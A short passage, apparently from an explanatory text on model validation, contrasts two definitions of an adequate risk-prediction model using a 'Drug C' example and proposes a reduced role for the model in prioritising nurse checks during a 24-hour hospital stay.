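The Drug C model, by contrast, meets the 2018 definition because competing models are no better, but it doesn't meet the engineering one because it doesn't perform well enough for the decision. The company could still give the model a smaller role, for example by keeping every patient in hospital for 24 hours and using the predicted risk to decide which patients nurses check most often.
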